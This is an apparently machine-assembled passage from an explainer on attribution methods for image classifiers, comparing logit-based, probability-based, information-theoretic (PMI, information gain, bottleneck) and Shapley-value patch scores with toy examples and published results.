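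Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, made this kind of change to the photograph classifier VGG19. They summed the activations in the top left corner of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. They drew heatmaps with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients (the output's response to very small changes inside the network) instead of removing anything. The maps based on logits now highlighted the top left corner, whether the target was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog, while the maps based on probabilities did not change.

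Further training wouldn't correct the altered network, because the training error depends only on the probabilities, which the added term doesn't change. Lerma and Lucas think ordinary training could conceivably produce something similar by accident, but they made their change by hand and don't show that it happens in practice. Their demonstration concerns gradients, but the cloth example shows that removing patches has the same weakness. A patch may cause a large logit change by raising the logits of every class, without affecting which class scores highest.

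### Probabilities flatten near 0 and 1

Probabilities have a fixed scale, but the same shift in a logit can change a probability a lot or hardly at all. In the table below, removing a patch lowers one class's logit by 2 and leaves the other classes' logits unchanged.

| Probability before | Probability after | Probability drop | Weight of evidence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 0.9993 | 0.0006 | 2.89 |
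| 0.99 | 0.931 | 0.059 | 2.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.381 | 2.89 |
| 0.01 | 0.0014 | 0.0086 | 2.89 |

A small change in the logit changes the probability p by about p(1 − p) times as much. That factor is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99. When a prediction is very confident, removing a patch that strongly supports it can therefore lower the probability only slightly.

Within one image, this flattening doesn't change how the patches rank. All patches share the same starting probability, so the probability drop and the weight of evidence both depend only on the probability after the removal, and both grow as that probability falls. The relative sizes of the scores do differ. Ignoring signs, the cloth's score is 2.2 times as large as the face's in probability and 3.5 times as large in bits.

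The spacing between scores matters when we average them. Images with very confident predictions contribute almost nothing to an average of probability drops over many images. Zintgraf and colleagues score each pixel by averaging over overlapping windows, so the choice between probability and log-odds can change how the pixels rank.

Log-odds become infinite at a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Zintgraf and colleagues avoid this by replacing each probability p with (pN + 1)/(N + K), where N is the number of training images and K the number of classes. With ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes, a probability of 1 becomes 0.9992, so the log-odds can't exceed about 10.3 bits. The correction brings back some of the flattening for extremely confident predictions.

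The flattening matters even more for methods that use gradients. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) generally favours probabilities, partly because the network is trained to get them right and partly because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change them. It makes an exception for methods such as Grad-CAM, which may do better with logits because their gradients nearly vanish when the network is confident. In the paper's few preliminary tests, maps based on the logarithm of the probability mostly looked the same as those based on the probability itself.

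### Elephants before and after the softmax

Zintgraf and colleagues drew elephant maps for the network AlexNet using two scores. They calculated the logit change, which they call the activation difference, before the softmax and the weight of evidence after it. The logit maps looked alike for all three kinds of elephant, and only the weight of evidence highlighted the ears. Photographs of dogs showed a similar pattern, with logit maps that hardly differed between breeds.

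The toy classifier reproduces the effect with its two cats:

| Removed | Logit change, leopard | Logit change, tiger | Weight of evidence, leopard | Weight of evidence, tiger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat face | 2 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| striped cloth | 0 | 1 | −1.33 | 1.44 |

Before the softmax, the face has the highest score for both cats. After it, the face nearly disappears from both maps, and the cloth has the strongest scores, positive in one map and negative in the other. The cloth has the same role as the elephant's ears.

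The logit maps are better for checking whether the classifier recognised the animal at all, because the face shows up on them. Zintgraf and colleagues point out that a class's probability can fall because the evidence for it has weakened or because another class has become more likely, and that the weight of evidence alone doesn't show which happened. Comparing the logit changes of both classes can show this.

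Comparing a few photographs by eye doesn't show how large the difference between the two kinds of map usually is, but the arithmetic behind the difference applies to any classifier with a softmax. The difference is easy to overlook. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) notes that attribution methods generally don't distinguish clearly between explaining logits and explaining probabilities.

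### A dog, a cat and 196 patches

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), a paper from research on language models, includes a recent example of a logit difference on image patches. It presents a method that learns which parts of a model matter most for an output, and applies it to one picture of a dog and a cat. The classifier was ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that splits the image into 196 patches. Its highest-scoring dog class was "basenji", with a logit of 8.14, and its highest-scoring cat class was "Siamese cat", with 7.59. The difference of 0.55 means that the classifier gave "basenji" about 1.7 times the probability of "Siamese cat".

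The method doesn't remove patches one at a time. It starts with a score of zero for every patch and repeats these steps 2,000 times:

1. Pick a random number k of patches to keep.
2. Turn the scores into a soft mask, with a value between 0 and 1 for each patch and a total of k. Patches with higher scores get values closer to 1.
3. Blend each patch with a block of its average colour according to its mask value, and run the classifier.
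4. Adjust the scores to make the basenji logit larger relative to the Siamese cat logit.

The number of patches, k, varies, so the scores have to give a useful order for any k. The fully pixelated picture, with every patch replaced by its average colour, is a nearly neutral starting point because neither animal leads by more than 0.01 logits.

The dog's face and paws scored highest, and the cat's face and ears scored lowest. Keeping the top 2% of the patches, about four, was enough to make "basenji" the most probable class. A logit difference suits a picture like this because a patch that raises the "basenji" and "Siamese cat" logits equally scores zero. If the rival class were another breed of dog, features common to both breeds would also add nothing to the score, and the dog's face might score lower.

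The method also beat four others, including one based on Shapley values, on a test that keeps the top-scoring patches and measures the logit difference. It scored 5.2, where 1 is the logit difference for the full image. Scores can exceed 1 because the full image contains the cat, which lowers the difference. But the test measures the same quantity that the method trains on, and Arora and colleagues tried only one image, so the result is weak evidence of how the methods compare in general. They conclude only that their algorithm also works on vision transformers.

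### Reading logits from patch tokens

A vision transformer can produce a logit for every patch without any patch being removed. The classifier's final layer normally turns only the classification token into logits, but it can also process a patch token, the list of numbers that represents a patch, because both tokens have the same length. The resulting leopard logit is the patch's score. A single forward pass gives all 196 scores.

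The idea of computing a logit for each patch comes from the Logit Lens, a 2020 technique for language models, whose final layer processes every token. In an image classifier, the final layer is trained only on the classification token, so it is an open question whether its output for a patch token means anything. A patch logit also differs from a logit change, because it doesn't measure how the prediction would change if the patch were missing.

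Some evidence suggests that individual image tokens carry usable information about the output. *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* (2026) studied models that answer questions about pictures, using images that can be seen as either a bird or a rabbit. The number of image tokens dominated by "bird" minus the number dominated by "rabbit" broadly tracked the difference between the final bird and rabbit logits. This result concerns only totals, so it doesn't show that each token's reading fits its place in the picture.

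In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) tested whether patch logits are higher on the object than on the background. They used outlines of the objects to compare the two averages in each photograph. They call a classifier aligned if the object's average is higher in more than two thirds of the photographs, and inverted if it is higher in fewer than one third. Between those thresholds, the map doesn't reliably separate object from background.

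Of 25 vision transformer classifiers, 19 were aligned, four were inverted and two fell in between. For most of the aligned classifiers, the object scored higher in over 90% of photographs. The table shows some of the contrasts.

| Classifier | Object scores higher (% of photographs) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 98.4 | 91.2 |
| ViT-B/16, trained with SAM | 6.4 | 92.4 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 92.2 | 95.6 |
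| DeiT-S/16 | 1.4 | 90.6 |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 63.5 | 92.6 |

The first two classifiers have the same architecture and similar accuracy. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a different way of adjusting the network during training, makes the map point away from the object. In the second-to-last layer of DINOv2-L/14, maps for animals are inverted, while maps for other things show no clear pattern.

Some of the maps could be inverted because the classifier relies on the background, but it is hard to believe that two equally accurate copies of ViT-B/16 rely on opposite parts of nearly every photograph. Schaffer and colleagues also ruled out the simpler explanation that object tokens contain larger numbers and so exaggerate negative logits. When they compared only the directions of the tokens, the maps from the four inverted classifiers stayed inverted.

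Models such as CLIP, which learn to match pictures with captions, have no fixed list of classes, so a patch's score was its similarity to the caption "a photo of a" followed by the class name. Every model of this kind was inverted, with the object scoring higher in 1.5% to 22.5% of photographs.

### Why patch logits can point away from the object

To find out what determines the direction, Schaffer and colleagues trained small vision transformers on artificial images. Each image was a square of random noise with a smaller square, the object, at a random position. Only the object depended on the class, so in these images an inverted map points away from the evidence.

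The strength of the background noise had the greatest influence. Classifiers tended to be aligned when the noise was much stronger than the variation in the object, and inverted when it was much weaker. When the two were about equally strong, the maps showed neither pattern. Almost all the classifiers at the two extremes were close to 100% accurate. Retraining on the same kind of data from a different random start sometimes changed the pattern.

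Their theorem shows how a perfect classifier can have either kind of map. It concerns a one-dimensional image in which one position holds the object and all the others hold noise, and a transformer with a single attention layer:

1. Each patch token contains a positive number e for every class, which measures how much that patch looks like an object of the class.
2. The best possible classifier adds up these numbers over all patches. Call the total v. The logit is ln(v), plus a constant for the class.
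3. Attention adds α × v to every token, where α is a number that depends on the network's weights. The classification token starts at 0, so it now contains α × v.
4. The final layer divides by α and takes the logarithm. For the classification token, this gives ln(v) whatever the value of α.
5. For a patch token, which contains e + α × v, the same final layer gives ln(e/α + v).

Patches with more evidence get higher logits if α is positive and lower logits if α is −1 or lower. If |α| is very large, e/α is close to zero and all patches get nearly the same logit.

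For example, suppose an image has one object patch with e = 6 and two background patches with e = 1 each. If we leave out the constant for the class, v = 8.

| α | Logit of the classification token | Patch logit, object | Patch logit, background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ln 8 = 2.08 | ln 14 = 2.64 | ln 9 = 2.20 |
| −1 | ln 8 = 2.08 | ln 2 = 0.69 | ln 7 = 1.95 |
| 100 | ln 8 = 2.08 | ln 8.06 = 2.09 | ln 8.01 = 2.08 |

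The classifier's output is identical in all three rows, and the theorem guarantees this for every image. Training depends only on outputs, so it can't favour one row over another. The theorem gives the direction of the map on average over images, and it requires that objects of the class differ statistically from the background.

The same example shows an advantage of scores based on removal. Two classifiers that give the same logits for every image can still have opposite patch logits. All four removal scores agree between them, however, because replacing the pixels of a patch changes both classifiers' logits by the same amount.

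The theorem proves that inverted maps are possible, but it doesn't show that α explains the difference between real classifiers such as ViT-B/16 and its SAM version. Schaffer and colleagues acknowledge that their model has one attention layer, a single object patch and tokens with more dimensions than there are classes, which many real transformers lack. Its final layer also takes a logarithm, whereas real ones are linear. They show that removing the logarithm leaves the predicted class and the direction of the map unchanged, although the probabilities are no longer exact. They advise checking the direction for each model before using patch logits as an explanation. A single check would not be enough for DINOv2-L/14, because its maps behave differently for animals and other objects.

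## Scores based on information

Scores based on information compare the logarithms of the class probabilities with and without a patch and give the difference in bits. Pointwise mutual information does this for one class, and information gain does so for all classes together. Other methods measure the information in a set of patches, or in the signal passing through one layer of the network.

### Pointwise mutual information

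In information theory, pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much one event changes the probability of another. Applied to a patch, the first event is seeing the patch's content when the rest of the image is already visible, and the second is the class:

PMI(c) = log₂ [p(c) / p′(c)]

As before, the prime marks a value after the patch is removed. A patch scores 1 bit if removing it halves the probability of the class, and −1 bit if removing it doubles the probability. Weight of evidence has the same form but uses odds instead of probabilities.

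Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed the formula in 2008 as "information difference", in the same work as weight of evidence. Yi and colleagues later applied it to image patches under its information-theoretic name, without citing the 2008 work.

In the four-patch example, removing the face lowers the leopard probability from 0.876 to 0.844, which gives a PMI of 0.053 bits. Removing the cloth instead raises it to 0.946, which gives −0.112 bits. Removing either spotted patch alone gives 0 bits, and removing both gives 1.75 bits.

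PMI ranks the patches of an image in the same order as the probability drop and the weight of evidence, provided the fillings are the same and the patches don't overlap. Only the spacing between the scores differs. Using a logarithm instead of subtracting two probabilities therefore doesn't change the ranking, though Yi and colleagues object that the subtraction has no sound theoretical basis.

When the classifier is confident, PMI can give only small negative scores. No probability can exceed 1, so PMI can't fall below log₂ p(c), which is −0.19 bits for "leopard", however strongly a patch counts against the class. Positive scores have no such limit, so evidence against the class looks faint on a PMI map of a confident prediction. The cloth's weight of evidence is −1.33 bits, because the odds also depend on the probability of "not leopard", which more than halves when the cloth is removed.

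### From logits to bits

The softmax formula gives the logarithm of a probability directly:

ln p(c) = z(c) − ln(sum of exp(z) over all classes)

Call the second term L. With one fixed filling, the classifier returns one set of logits before the removal and one set after it, and subtracting the two versions of the formula gives

PMI(c) in natural units = [z(c) − z′(c)] − [L − L′]

PMI is the logit change minus the change in L. Dividing by ln 2 = 0.693 converts it to bits. For "leopard", the numbers are:

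| Removed | Logit change | Change in L | PMI (natural units) | PMI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flank or leg alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat face | 2 | 1.963 | 0.037 | 0.053 |
| striped cloth | 0 | 0.078 | −0.078 | −0.112 |
| flank and leg together | 3 | 1.784 | 1.216 | 1.75 |

The face adds 2 to the leopard logit, but it adds almost as much to L because it also raises the tiger logit. The cloth does not change the leopard logit and raises L slightly by raising the tiger logit.

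The subtraction also solves the problem that logits have no fixed zero. If a patch adds 4 to every logit, L also rises by 4, and the two changes cancel.

With several sampled fillings, the identity holds for each filling but not for the average, because the usual procedure averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm. In the earlier variant of the toy classifier that uses only the flank, nine of ten fillings contained spots and the average leopard probability was 0.814, which gives a PMI of 0.105 bits. Computing a PMI for each filling and then averaging gives 0.175 bits. Averaging the PMIs can never give a smaller value than averaging the probabilities first, because the logarithm is concave.

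### Information gain

Information gain compares the whole list of class probabilities. It is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the probabilities for the full image from those without the patch:

information gain = sum over all classes of p(c) × log₂ [p(c) / p′(c)]

The logarithm in each term is the PMI of that class. As Yi and colleagues point out, information gain is therefore the average of PMI over the classes, weighted by the probabilities the classifier predicts for the full image. The toy classifier has only three classes, so the average is short:

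| Class | Probability, full image | PMI of the face (bits) | PMI of the cloth (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| leopard | 0.876 | 0.053 | −0.112 |
| tiger | 0.118 | 0.053 | 1.330 |
| car | 0.006 | −2.832 | −0.112 |
| weighted average (information gain) | | 0.036 | 0.059 |

The cloth is evidence against "leopard" but has a higher information gain than the face. It raises the classifier's probability for "tiger" from 0.047 to 0.118. This shifts the predictions more than the face does, since the face mostly rules out "car", which was already unlikely.

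Information gain measures how far a patch moves the class probabilities, in either direction. It is the weighted average of ln[p′(c)/p(c)] with its sign reversed, and it can't be negative. Because the logarithm is concave, that weighted average is at most the logarithm of the weighted average of p′(c)/p(c), which is ln 1 = 0. Evidence against one class must raise the probability of another, and the average includes both effects.

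Information gain has no sign, so a map of it doesn't show whether a bright patch helped or hurt the winning class. That requires a PMI map.

### Sampled fillings on VGG19

Yi and colleagues published their method in 2020 and revised the paper in 2021. For each 8 by 8 patch, they average VGG19's probabilities over eight PatchSampler fillings and compute both scores from the average. Every forward pass returns the probabilities of all 1,000 classes, so PMI maps for other classes and the information gain map require almost no extra computation. One pair of maps took less than 30 minutes on a single GPU of the time. Two samples per patch gave almost the same maps as eight, and the team estimated that wider steps between patches could cut the time to a couple of minutes.

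The examples of negative evidence are the most useful part of the paper. VGG19 mistook an ox for a hartebeest, a large African antelope. In the PMI map for "ox", the animal's face counted in favour and its horns against, while in the map for "hartebeest" the horns counted in favour. All the hartebeests in the ImageNet training pictures have horns and some of the oxen don't, so horns are some evidence for "hartebeest" over "ox".

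In a photograph of a bell cote (a small structure that houses a bell), the bell supported the class "bell cote", and a clock counted against it because the clock supported "analog clock". VGG19 classified a parachute as a balloon because of its orange fabric, although the ropes counted against "balloon". The face of a snow leopard supported both "snow leopard" and "tiger", much as the cat face does in the toy classifier.

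To check that negative evidence really was negative, the team removed increasing amounts of it from ImageNet test images, and the average probability of the top class rose. In some cases, the PMI map also revealed an association the classifier had learned. For "swing", the person counted for more than the swing, since most of the training pictures show somebody riding one. For "Band Aid", the evidence was the printed brand name, and erasing a couple of letters lowered the probability considerably. The team did not conclude that the classifier can read, because it may have learned only what that lettering looks like.

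Information gain is most helpful when no class stands out. For one picture, VGG19's top three classes were zucchini (0.20), slug (0.18) and acorn (0.14). A map for any one of these would explain only a low-probability prediction. The information gain map marked a plant at the bottom of the picture as the object being classified.

On 5,000 random ImageNet test images, deleting pixels in order of their PMI lowered the class probability faster, on average, than following the maps of the other methods based on removing or masking parts of the image. This held whether grey or CA-GAN's content filled the gaps. With CA-GAN's fillings, PMI also beat two gradient-based methods, the regression method LIME and KernelSHAP, which approximates Shapley values. (Whether deletion measures faithfulness is a separate question.)

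These results are probably due to the fillings, since PMI by itself ranks patches similarly to the simpler scores. The team's comparison of fillings, which used PMI throughout, supports this.

Information gain maps did surprisingly well on the same test even though they aren't specific to any one class. Yi and colleagues suggest that regions which separate the most likely classes also carry the most information overall. A simpler explanation may be that when one class has a probability close to 1, it dominates the weighted average, so information gain is nearly the same as PMI for patches that support that class.

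### Choosing an informative set

Scoring patches one at a time misses the spots in the toy picture. The flank and the leg each have a PMI and an information gain of zero, yet removing both has an information gain of 1.22 bits. Another approach is to find a small set of patches S that maximises the mutual information I(X_S; Y), the average reduction in uncertainty about the output Y from seeing the patches in S. *Learning to Explain* (2018) trains a neural network to choose such a set for each image.

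For the toy picture, we can score each set of patches by hiding all the other patches and computing the divergence between the classifier's probabilities for the full image and for the masked one. A smaller divergence means a better set.

| Patches kept | Divergence from the full prediction (bits) |
|---|---|
| flank or leg | 0.10 |
| cat face | 0.54 |
| striped cloth | 1.49 |
| flank and face | 0.059 |
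| flank and cloth | 0.036 |

If the explanation can include only one patch, the best choice is a spotted one, which scored zero when patches were removed one at a time. If it can include two, the best pair is a spotted patch and the cloth. The cloth is included because the aim is to reproduce the classifier's output, including its uncertainty about the tiger.

Yi and colleagues claim that their method can also solve this selection problem, because it measures the information in each patch directly. The toy classifier is a counterexample. The best single patch to keep is a spotted one, but PMI ranks the face first and information gain ranks the cloth first.

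Trying every set is out of the question for real images. There are about 60 million ways to choose 4 patches out of 196. *Learning to Explain* avoids the search with two networks that train together:

1. The selector looks at the whole image and picks k patches or pixels.
2. The guesser receives only those and predicts the classifier's output.
3. Training adjusts both networks so that the guesses improve.

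This works because of an inequality. If q(Y | X_S) is the guesser's prediction and H(Y) the overall uncertainty about the output, then

I(X_S; Y) ≥ H(Y) + average of log q(Y | X_S)

H(Y) doesn't depend on the selector, so better guesses of Y raise a lower bound on the mutual information. A hard choice of k patches provides no gradient for training, so the method replaces it with a soft mask with values close to 0 or 1.

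After training, the selector can explain an image in one forward pass. Yi and colleagues note that the method blacks out whatever it doesn't select, and that its only demonstration on images used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on a black background.

### The signalling objection

The selector receives the whole image, so it can determine the class. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) argues that such methods can learn to encode the prediction in the explanation. Suppose the selector always picks the top left patch for a leopard and the top right patch for a tiger, and both patches show only sky. The guesser learns which class each position indicates and predicts the classifier's output perfectly, even though the classifier doesn't use the sky.

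Two patches are enough for such a code. The 196 patches form 19,110 pairs, so a selector could give each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes its own pair.

The trick works because the training rewards something other than what the method should measure. *Have We Learned to Explain?* defines the goal as a minimal set of features whose values alone lead to the same prediction as the full input. Measuring this requires treating the positions as if they had been fixed in advance. However, the guesser also learns from the selector's choice of positions for this image, which carries information that isn't in the patches.

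Covert and colleagues use their own framework to reach a similar conclusion, that a network predicting from partial inputs approximates the correct probabilities only if the visible parts are chosen independently of the image during training. *Learning to Explain* breaks this condition, and so does INVASE, a related method that also decides how many features to select. Jethani and colleagues introduced REAL-X in 2021 in response to this problem. It trains the guesser on sets chosen independently of the image. The guesser can then make only a vague guess from a patch of sky, wherever the patch lies, so the selector gains nothing by choosing it.

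This repair doesn't fix a second problem. The toy classifier uses only the flank, but if spotted legs generally go with spotted flanks, seeing a spotted leg makes it likely that the flank is spotted and hence that the output is "leopard". The leg is then informative about the output, so an honest selector may pick it even though the classifier never uses it. Covert and colleagues describe this as a general property of explanations that fill hidden parts according to what is likely. The problem doesn't arise when a single patch is removed from the full image. If only the leg is missing, this classifier's output is the same for every filling, so the leg scores exactly zero.

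### A causal variant

*Causally-Informed Instance-Wise Feature Selection for Explaining Visual Classifiers* (Tan, 2025) addresses the second problem by instead maximising I(X_S; Y | X_rest), the information that the selected patches add when all the others are visible. This equals the average information gain from removing the whole set at once, so the method extends the single-patch score to sets. The unused leg would now get no credit, and a two-patch selector could pick the two spotted patches in the original toy classifier, because the other patches can't replace the information lost when both are removed.

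This quantity is hard to estimate for high-dimensional images. Tan computes the entropies without a guesser, using a table of similarities between the images in each training batch.

The tests used two-class tasks and measured how often the original classifier gave the same answer when it saw only the selected patches:

| Task and share visible | Causal variant | INVASE | Learning to Explain | Grad-CAM |
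|---|---|---|---|---|
| digits 3 and 8, 4 patches of 4 × 4 pixels | 0.951 | 0.945 | 0.940 | 0.802 |
| birds and trucks, 20% of pixels | 0.608 | 0.582 | 0.513 | 0.576 |
| birds and trucks, 40% of pixels | 0.785 | 0.752 | 0.661 | 0.703 |

The causal variant ranked first in every task. On the digits, its lead over INVASE was about the size of the variation between runs (0.006 to 0.007). The classifiers were small networks with two or three convolutional layers, and it is unclear whether the ranking would hold for 1,000 classes or for a vision transformer.

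The test also doesn't match the method's aim, because it checks whether the selected patches are sufficient on their own, while the conditional information measures what the classifier loses without them. The claim that the method is "causal" relies on a diagram with arrows from the patches to the output and none between the patches. The proof requires the patches to be independent, but neighbouring patches in a photograph are strongly related.

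The paper doesn't discuss signalling, but its test gives some protection against it because the original classifier never trained together with a selector and so can't have learned a code. *Learning to Explain* scored 0.513 on birds and trucks, where chance is 0.5. We'd expect a score like that if the selector's choices were useful only to its guesser, but also if the classifier performed poorly on images that are four-fifths hidden. The low scores of the other methods suggest that the second explanation accounts for much of the result.

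### Noise as a bottleneck

*Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) presents information bottleneck attribution, which gradually removes information by adding noise inside the network. The method measures how much of the signal can be lost before the prediction gets worse.

It works on a feature map, the grid of activations that a convolutional network produces at an intermediate layer. Each position on the grid still corresponds roughly to a place in the image. The method mixes every activation R with random noise ε:

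Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

The noise has the same mean and variance as the activation usually has across images. When λ is 1, the activation passes unchanged, and when λ is 0, only noise gets through. The network's own weights stay fixed. For each image, the method adjusts the values of λ to minimise

loss = classification error + β × information

The first term is the cross-entropy, which is low when the correct class has a high probability. The second measures how much information Z still contains about R. A larger β penalises this information more heavily, so more of the map turns to noise. The values of λ start at about 0.993. The method then takes ten optimisation steps, each with ten noisy copies of the image, so a heatmap requires 100 runs of the network.

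The exact amount of information isn't computable, because it depends on the distribution of Z over all possible images. Schulz and colleagues replace that distribution with a simpler one, Q, in which every activation follows its own normal distribution independently of the rest. The true information then equals

I(R; Z) = average divergence of Z given R from Q − divergence of Z's true distribution from Q

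A divergence is never negative, so leaving out the last term can only make the result too large. The first term alone is therefore an upper bound, and it has a simple formula. If r is the activation's distance from its mean in standard deviations, its contribution in natural units is

−ln(1 − λ) + ½ [(1 − λ)² + λ²r² − 1]

With λ = 0.5, an activation two standard deviations above its mean contributes 0.82 nats, or 1.18 bits. An activation at its mean still contributes 0.46 bits, because learning that a value is average is also information. With λ = 0, the contribution is zero. The heatmap is the sum of all channels' contributions at each position, enlarged to the size of the image. In one photograph, the monkeys' faces scored up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree scored close to zero.

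### What a zero guarantees

Because the score is an upper bound on the information a region transmits, a region that scores zero bits transmits nothing, and the network still reaches the correct class without it. Schulz and colleagues conclude that information from the region isn't necessary for the prediction. They add that the network may still use that information when there is no noise.

For example, a bottleneck could keep the flank and turn the leg into noise, which gives the leg zero bits. The guarantee holds, since the classifier doesn't need the leg. But the bottleneck could equally have kept the leg and turned the flank into noise, and a reader who saw only one map might conclude that one of the two spotted patches plays no part. The paper acknowledges that the method may discard some of the evidence when an image contains several copies of an object, and that maps vary slightly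 between runs.

Another problem is that the loss rewards a high probability for the correct class, so the optimisation can remove evidence against that class. ResNet-50 alone classified 76.0% of the images correctly. With a bottleneck fitted to each image and a small penalty on information (β = 1/k, where k is the number of activations in the feature map), it classified 100% correctly. At β = 100/k, the bottleneck also removed evidence for the correct class, and accuracy fell to 42.7%.

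For the roughly one image in four that the network misclassified, the map therefore shows evidence for a class the network didn't predict. Even for correct predictions, the ox's horns would turn into noise and look the same as empty background on the map, whereas PMI separates the two.

On 11,849 ImageNet images, the method placed 62.0% of its highest-scoring pixels inside the object's bounding box for ResNet-50 and 59.3% for VGG-16. The best of the other methods reached 46.8% and 44.1%, and occlusion with 14-pixel patches reached 34.1% and 35.8%. Another test deletes image tiles in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and compares the two curves. On this test the method did about as well as the best gradient-based method (0.573 against 0.577 for ResNet-50 with 14-pixel tiles, 0.585 against 0.576 for VGG-16).

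The team also trained a second network to predict λ directly, which produces a heatmap much faster. This network scored lower on most of these tests, and they recommend fitting the bottleneck to each image.

### From feature maps to pixels

A feature map is coarser than the image, so enlarging it blurs the result. InputIBA, a 2021 successor, extends the bottleneck to the pixels. *Diffusion Models for Attribution* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) also adds noise to the pixels but calculates the information differently. Pixels don't follow the normal distributions that Schulz and colleagues assume for activations, so the new method uses a classical result from information theory: the information in a noisy signal equals half the error of the best possible denoiser, added up over all noise levels from pure noise to the level in question.

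For each image, one network learns how much noise every pixel value can take before the prediction suffers. A second network learns to remove noise, and its errors supply the number for each pixel. On 1,000 ImageNet images and VGG16, the results were:

| Method | Pixel values needed for 90% confidence | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion bottleneck | 2.5% | 0.854 |
| InputIBA | 13.2% | 0.841 |
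| Feature-map bottleneck (2020) | 16.5% | 0.774 |
| HSIC-Attribution | 82.1% | 0.145 |
| Integrated Gradients | 99.5% | 0.156 |

The first test starts with an image of pure noise and restores pixel values in order of their scores until the classifier is 90% confident. A 224×224 colour image has about 150,000 values, so 2.5% is fewer than 4,000. The three bottleneck methods have an advantage on this test because they choose what to keep by checking whether the prediction holds under noise. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, does not make this check. On the second test, the diffusion method is barely ahead of InputIBA.

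It is also doubtful whether the map's numbers are bits in the intended sense. As printed, the procedure trains the denoiser on the single image being explained. A denoiser that had memorised the image would make no errors, and the formula would then assign zero information to every pixel, so the scores would depend on when training stops.

Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, still control information with noise but no longer measure it in bits. Their method, Reveal-IG, starts with pure noise and gradually concentrates it around the real image. It records how the average logit of the class changes along the way and credits the changes to the pixels. The scores add up to the total change in that average, and negative scores show evidence against the class.

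The paper compared the method with seven gradient-based methods on 1,000 ImageNet images, but not with any bottleneck method. When only pixels with positive scores counted, its insertion minus deletion score was 0.495 on ViT-B/16, where the next best method scored 0.269, and 0.234 on ResNet-50, where the next best scored 0.104. When the test ignored signs, its lead on ViT-B/16 nearly disappeared, and another method did slightly better on ResNet-50. The method scores individual pixels, so a patch map would require summing the scores within each patch.

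### Are bits an absolute scale?

Yi and colleagues write that their maps measure the actual amount of information each feature delivers. Schulz and colleagues say that bits allow comparisons between models, inputs and regions. If so, 2 bits on one map would mean the same as 2 bits on another, which isn't true of logits.

The two papers' scores measure different quantities and can't be converted into each other. PMI and information gain measure information about the class. Identifying one of 1,000 equally likely classes takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. The bottleneck score measures how much information from the activations gets through, whether or not it is relevant to the class. A thousand pixels at 3 bits each add up to 3,000 bits, but this total counts some information more than once because neighbouring activations overlap in content.

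PMI and information gain also describe the classifier's output, which may be wrong. According to VGG19, the horns carried information about the label "hartebeest", but the animal was an ox. Covert and colleagues give two conditions under which the scores would also describe the true label. Hidden parts would have to be filled in according to their real probabilities given the visible parts, and the classifier would have to be optimal, meaning it returns the true probability of every class. They concede that the second condition rarely holds in practice. The scores need only the first condition to describe information about the output.

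Many fillings fail even that one. By the same analysis, covering a patch with a fixed colour is consistent only with a world where the hidden patch always has that colour. For the toy classifier that uses only the flank, the flank scores 1.75 bits when a cover hides the spots, but only 0.105 bits when the filling comes from the generator that usually restores them.

Calibration matters too. A classifier is calibrated if, among the images to which it gives a probability of 0.8, about 80% belong to the class. Dividing all logits by a constant is a common way to correct overconfidence, and it never changes which class comes first. It does change the bits. Halving the toy classifier's logits lowers the probability of "leopard" from 0.876 to 0.690, and the PMI scores become:

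| Removed | Original logits (bits) | Halved logits (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| flank and leg together | 1.75 | 1.06 |
| cat face | 0.053 | 0.134 |
| striped cloth | −0.112 | −0.152 |

Halving lowers the information score of the spots and raises that of the face. The spots score 33 times as many bits as the face in the original classifier, and about 8 times as many after halving. The two classifiers give the same answer for every image, but no single conversion factor would make their scores match. Differences in bits between two models therefore partly reflect differences in how confident the models are.

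A narrower interpretation of PMI is valid for any classifier and any filling. A score of 1 bit means that replacing the patch with that filling halves the probability the classifier gives to the class, and a score of zero means that the replacement doesn't change the probability.

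## Shapley values of patches

Removing one patch at a time gives the toy classifier's two spotted patches scores of zero, because each can substitute for the other. The Shapley value instead averages how much revealing a patch adds to the classifier's output across many partly hidden versions of the image. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953, in game theory, as a way to divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Here the patches are the players and the classifier's output is the payoff.

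A patch's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that patch is revealed. The patches are revealed one by one, starting from an empty image, and the average is taken over every possible order.

Four patches can appear in 4! = 24 orders. The flank comes before the leg in 12 of them and adds 3 to the leopard logit. In the other 12, the leg has already added the 3 points and the flank adds nothing. The flank's Shapley value is therefore 1.5, and so is the leg's.

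Many orders lead to the same comparison, so the formula groups them. If n is the number of patches, v the value function and S any set of patches without patch i, then

Shapley value of patch i = sum over all S of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

where |S| is the number of patches in S. The factor in front is the share of orders in which exactly the patches in S come before patch i. For the flank and S = {face}, it is 1! × 2! / 4! = 1/12, because 2 of the 24 orders begin with the face and then the flank.

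### Four axioms

Shapley proved that only one way of dividing the payoff satisfies four conditions, which Sarpong and Commey list as axioms. They assume that the empty image has a value of 0, which we can ensure by subtracting the classifier's output for the empty image from its output for every image.

| Axiom | Requirement | Meaning for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The scores add up to the full image's output minus the empty image's output. | The scores for the leopard logit add up to 5. |
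| Symmetry | Two patches with the same effect on every set of other patches get the same score. | The flank and the leg get the same score, wherever they are in the picture. |
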